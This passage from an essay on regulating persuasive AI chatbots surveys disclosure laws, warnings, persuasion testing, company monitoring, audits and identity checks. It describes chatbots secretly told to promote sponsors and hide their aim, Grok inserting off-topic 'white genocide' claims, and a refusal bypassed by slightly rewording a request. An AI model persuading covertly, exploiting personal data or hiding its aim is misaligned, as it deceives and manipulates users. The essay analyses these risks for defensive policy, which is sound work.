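American states have taken narrower approaches:

- A California law passed in 2018 bans bots that hide what they are in order to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable under it.
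- Utah requires businesses to disclose that a chatbot is an AI when a customer clearly asks, and some licensed professions must disclose it unprompted in high-risk conversations.
- New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start and at least every three hours during a continuing conversation.
- California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users known to be children.

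The reminders help users who forget they are talking to an AI, which matters most for companion chatbots that people talk to for hours. But the resident could get a clear reminder every three hours and still not know that a filter company was paying for the chatbot, that it was designed to sell filters, or that it was using the baby's age to choose its arguments.

The EU's regulation on political advertising requires more disclosure. Ads must include the sponsor's name and, when advertisers use personal data to target people, an explanation of the main targeting criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the regulation as a model for regulating persuasive chatbots, which it does not currently cover.

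### Naming the sponsor and the aim

The fall from 13.1 points to 6.3 is the best evidence for telling people what a chatbot is trying to do, but it is weaker evidence for naming the sponsor. Every group in that experiment, including the one without a notice, had heard that the chatbot came from "a campaign promoting this policy". The chatbot still persuaded people who had only this general idea of who was behind it. The notice that reduced persuasion described the chatbot's aim, its methods and its instruction to hide the aim, so it is unclear which part mattered most.

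Disclosure had less effect in a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot told to promote sponsored books. Warning people that the chatbot would promote some books and adding "Sponsored" labels lowered the chatbot figure to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

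One possible reason is that people had less of an existing opinion to defend. Someone asked to change a political opinion can keep the old one, but a person looking for a new book may not mind that the suggestion is sponsored. The result is a bad sign for the resident, who may know little about filters and want a recommendation.

The main objection to disclosing a sponsor or aim is that it relies on the operator to tell the truth. The filter company might comply because it has a business to lose, but an influence operation would omit this information, just as deceptive actors omit AI labels.

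A general warning avoids this problem because it requires no information about the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut the change in political views by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

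But warnings can also weaken persuasion that helps people. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party made the correction 28% less effective. This warning was more pointed than Orchinik and Rand's, which did not significantly lower trust in AI overall. Still, a warning on every political chat could make people less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones. Labels cause the same problem when they lower belief in accurate posts. The warning's effect might also fade as people get used to it.

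### Testing models before release

Developers could measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it, and add safeguards if it exceeds a set level. Such tests can detect differences between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

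Researchers can also test how well a safeguard would work. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second study, limiting the AI's replies to human length and speed removed about 30% of its persuasive effect. But the same limit would make a chatbot much less useful to someone who wanted a full answer.

The main objection to persuasion tests is that they start with a persuasive conversation already under way. Velez and colleagues found that a model can do very well on such a test and still change few minds in everyday use. They recommend also measuring how often persuasive content reaches users.

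It also matters which outcome a test measures. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. In one study, providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to act, for instance by signing a petition. A model could therefore pass a test based on opinions alone and still be unusually good at getting people to act.

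### Monitoring by AI companies

AI companies can see how people use their models, including in private conversations that no label or fact-checker reaches. OpenAI has used this access to find and ban influence operations and scammers, without relying on them to disclose anything.

Persuasion is harder to stop at the point of request, because requests for ordinary campaign material look much the same. While preparing their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that OpenAI's model refused 5 of 10 requests to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". After they reworded the request slightly, it complied all ten times. A propagandist could do the same, or run an open model on a private computer, where no company monitors its use.

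A company's own monitoring also doesn't help when the company is responsible. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Users noticed because the claims were out of place. A subtler change might have gone unreported, and the company would have had little reason to announce it.

### Access for independent researchers

Outsiders could look for hidden persuasion by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits because a chatbot's arguments must appear in its answers to persuade anyone. When they tested their secret instructions on 100 real opening messages, the chatbot brought up basic income in 30% of cases when told to support it and 23% when told to oppose it. An auditor who sent those messages every month would soon notice the chatbot bringing up basic income.

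An audit with invented users could miss arguments that depend on what a chatbot knows about a real user. If the filter company targeted only parents of babies, an auditor with a blank account would see nothing unusual. Finding this targeting would require records of real conversations, and the main objection to sharing those is privacy. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because they often contained personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts marked with how persuasive they were to train more persuasive AI.

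Companies can publish aggregate figures instead. An Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Such figures protect users, but outsiders have to trust the company's count unless someone independent can check it.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest social media platforms. This could help them find networks of fake accounts, whether or not the accounts use AI.

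### Rules against manipulation

A law could ban deceptive persuasion directly, whatever tool produced it. It would cover an AI-generated mayor, an old recording with a false date and a salesperson who lies about the water. This would fit the problem much better than a rule about AI, because most of the misleading images in the collection of corrected posts from X were real photographs with false captions. Consumer law already forbids many false claims by sellers. The AI Act bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but only when an AI system uses them.

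It is hard to decide what counts as manipulation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was more persuasive mainly because it supplied more claims, as a good teacher or campaigner might. In the bookshop experiment, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. After they learned about the hidden promotion, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it, so a court might struggle to say how the promotion had harmed them.

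A narrower ban on knowingly false claims would be clearer, but enforcing it would require proving what the speaker knew, which is harder than proving that a label is missing. Governments could also use a ban on political falsehoods against their opponents.

### Verified accounts

Platforms could require each account to prove that a real person is behind it, but would not have to publish the person's name. This would make it harder to run hundreds of accounts like those aimed at Canadians, and harder for a banned operator to return. It would also address the false identities in the Reddit experiment more directly than a label on each comment would. Hackenburg and colleagues expect tighter identity checks to limit whom persuasive AI can reach, but they did not test this.

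A verified person can still post whatever an AI writes. Hackenburg and colleagues had to disable copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human conversations in their study, which no social network could reasonably do. Paid actors reading AI-written scripts would also pass an identity check.

Requiring proof of identity would most harm people who need to be anonymous. A real assault survivor might not post if a platform first demanded a passport, even if it promised to keep their name secret. A leak of the platform's records could expose everyone who had trusted that promise.
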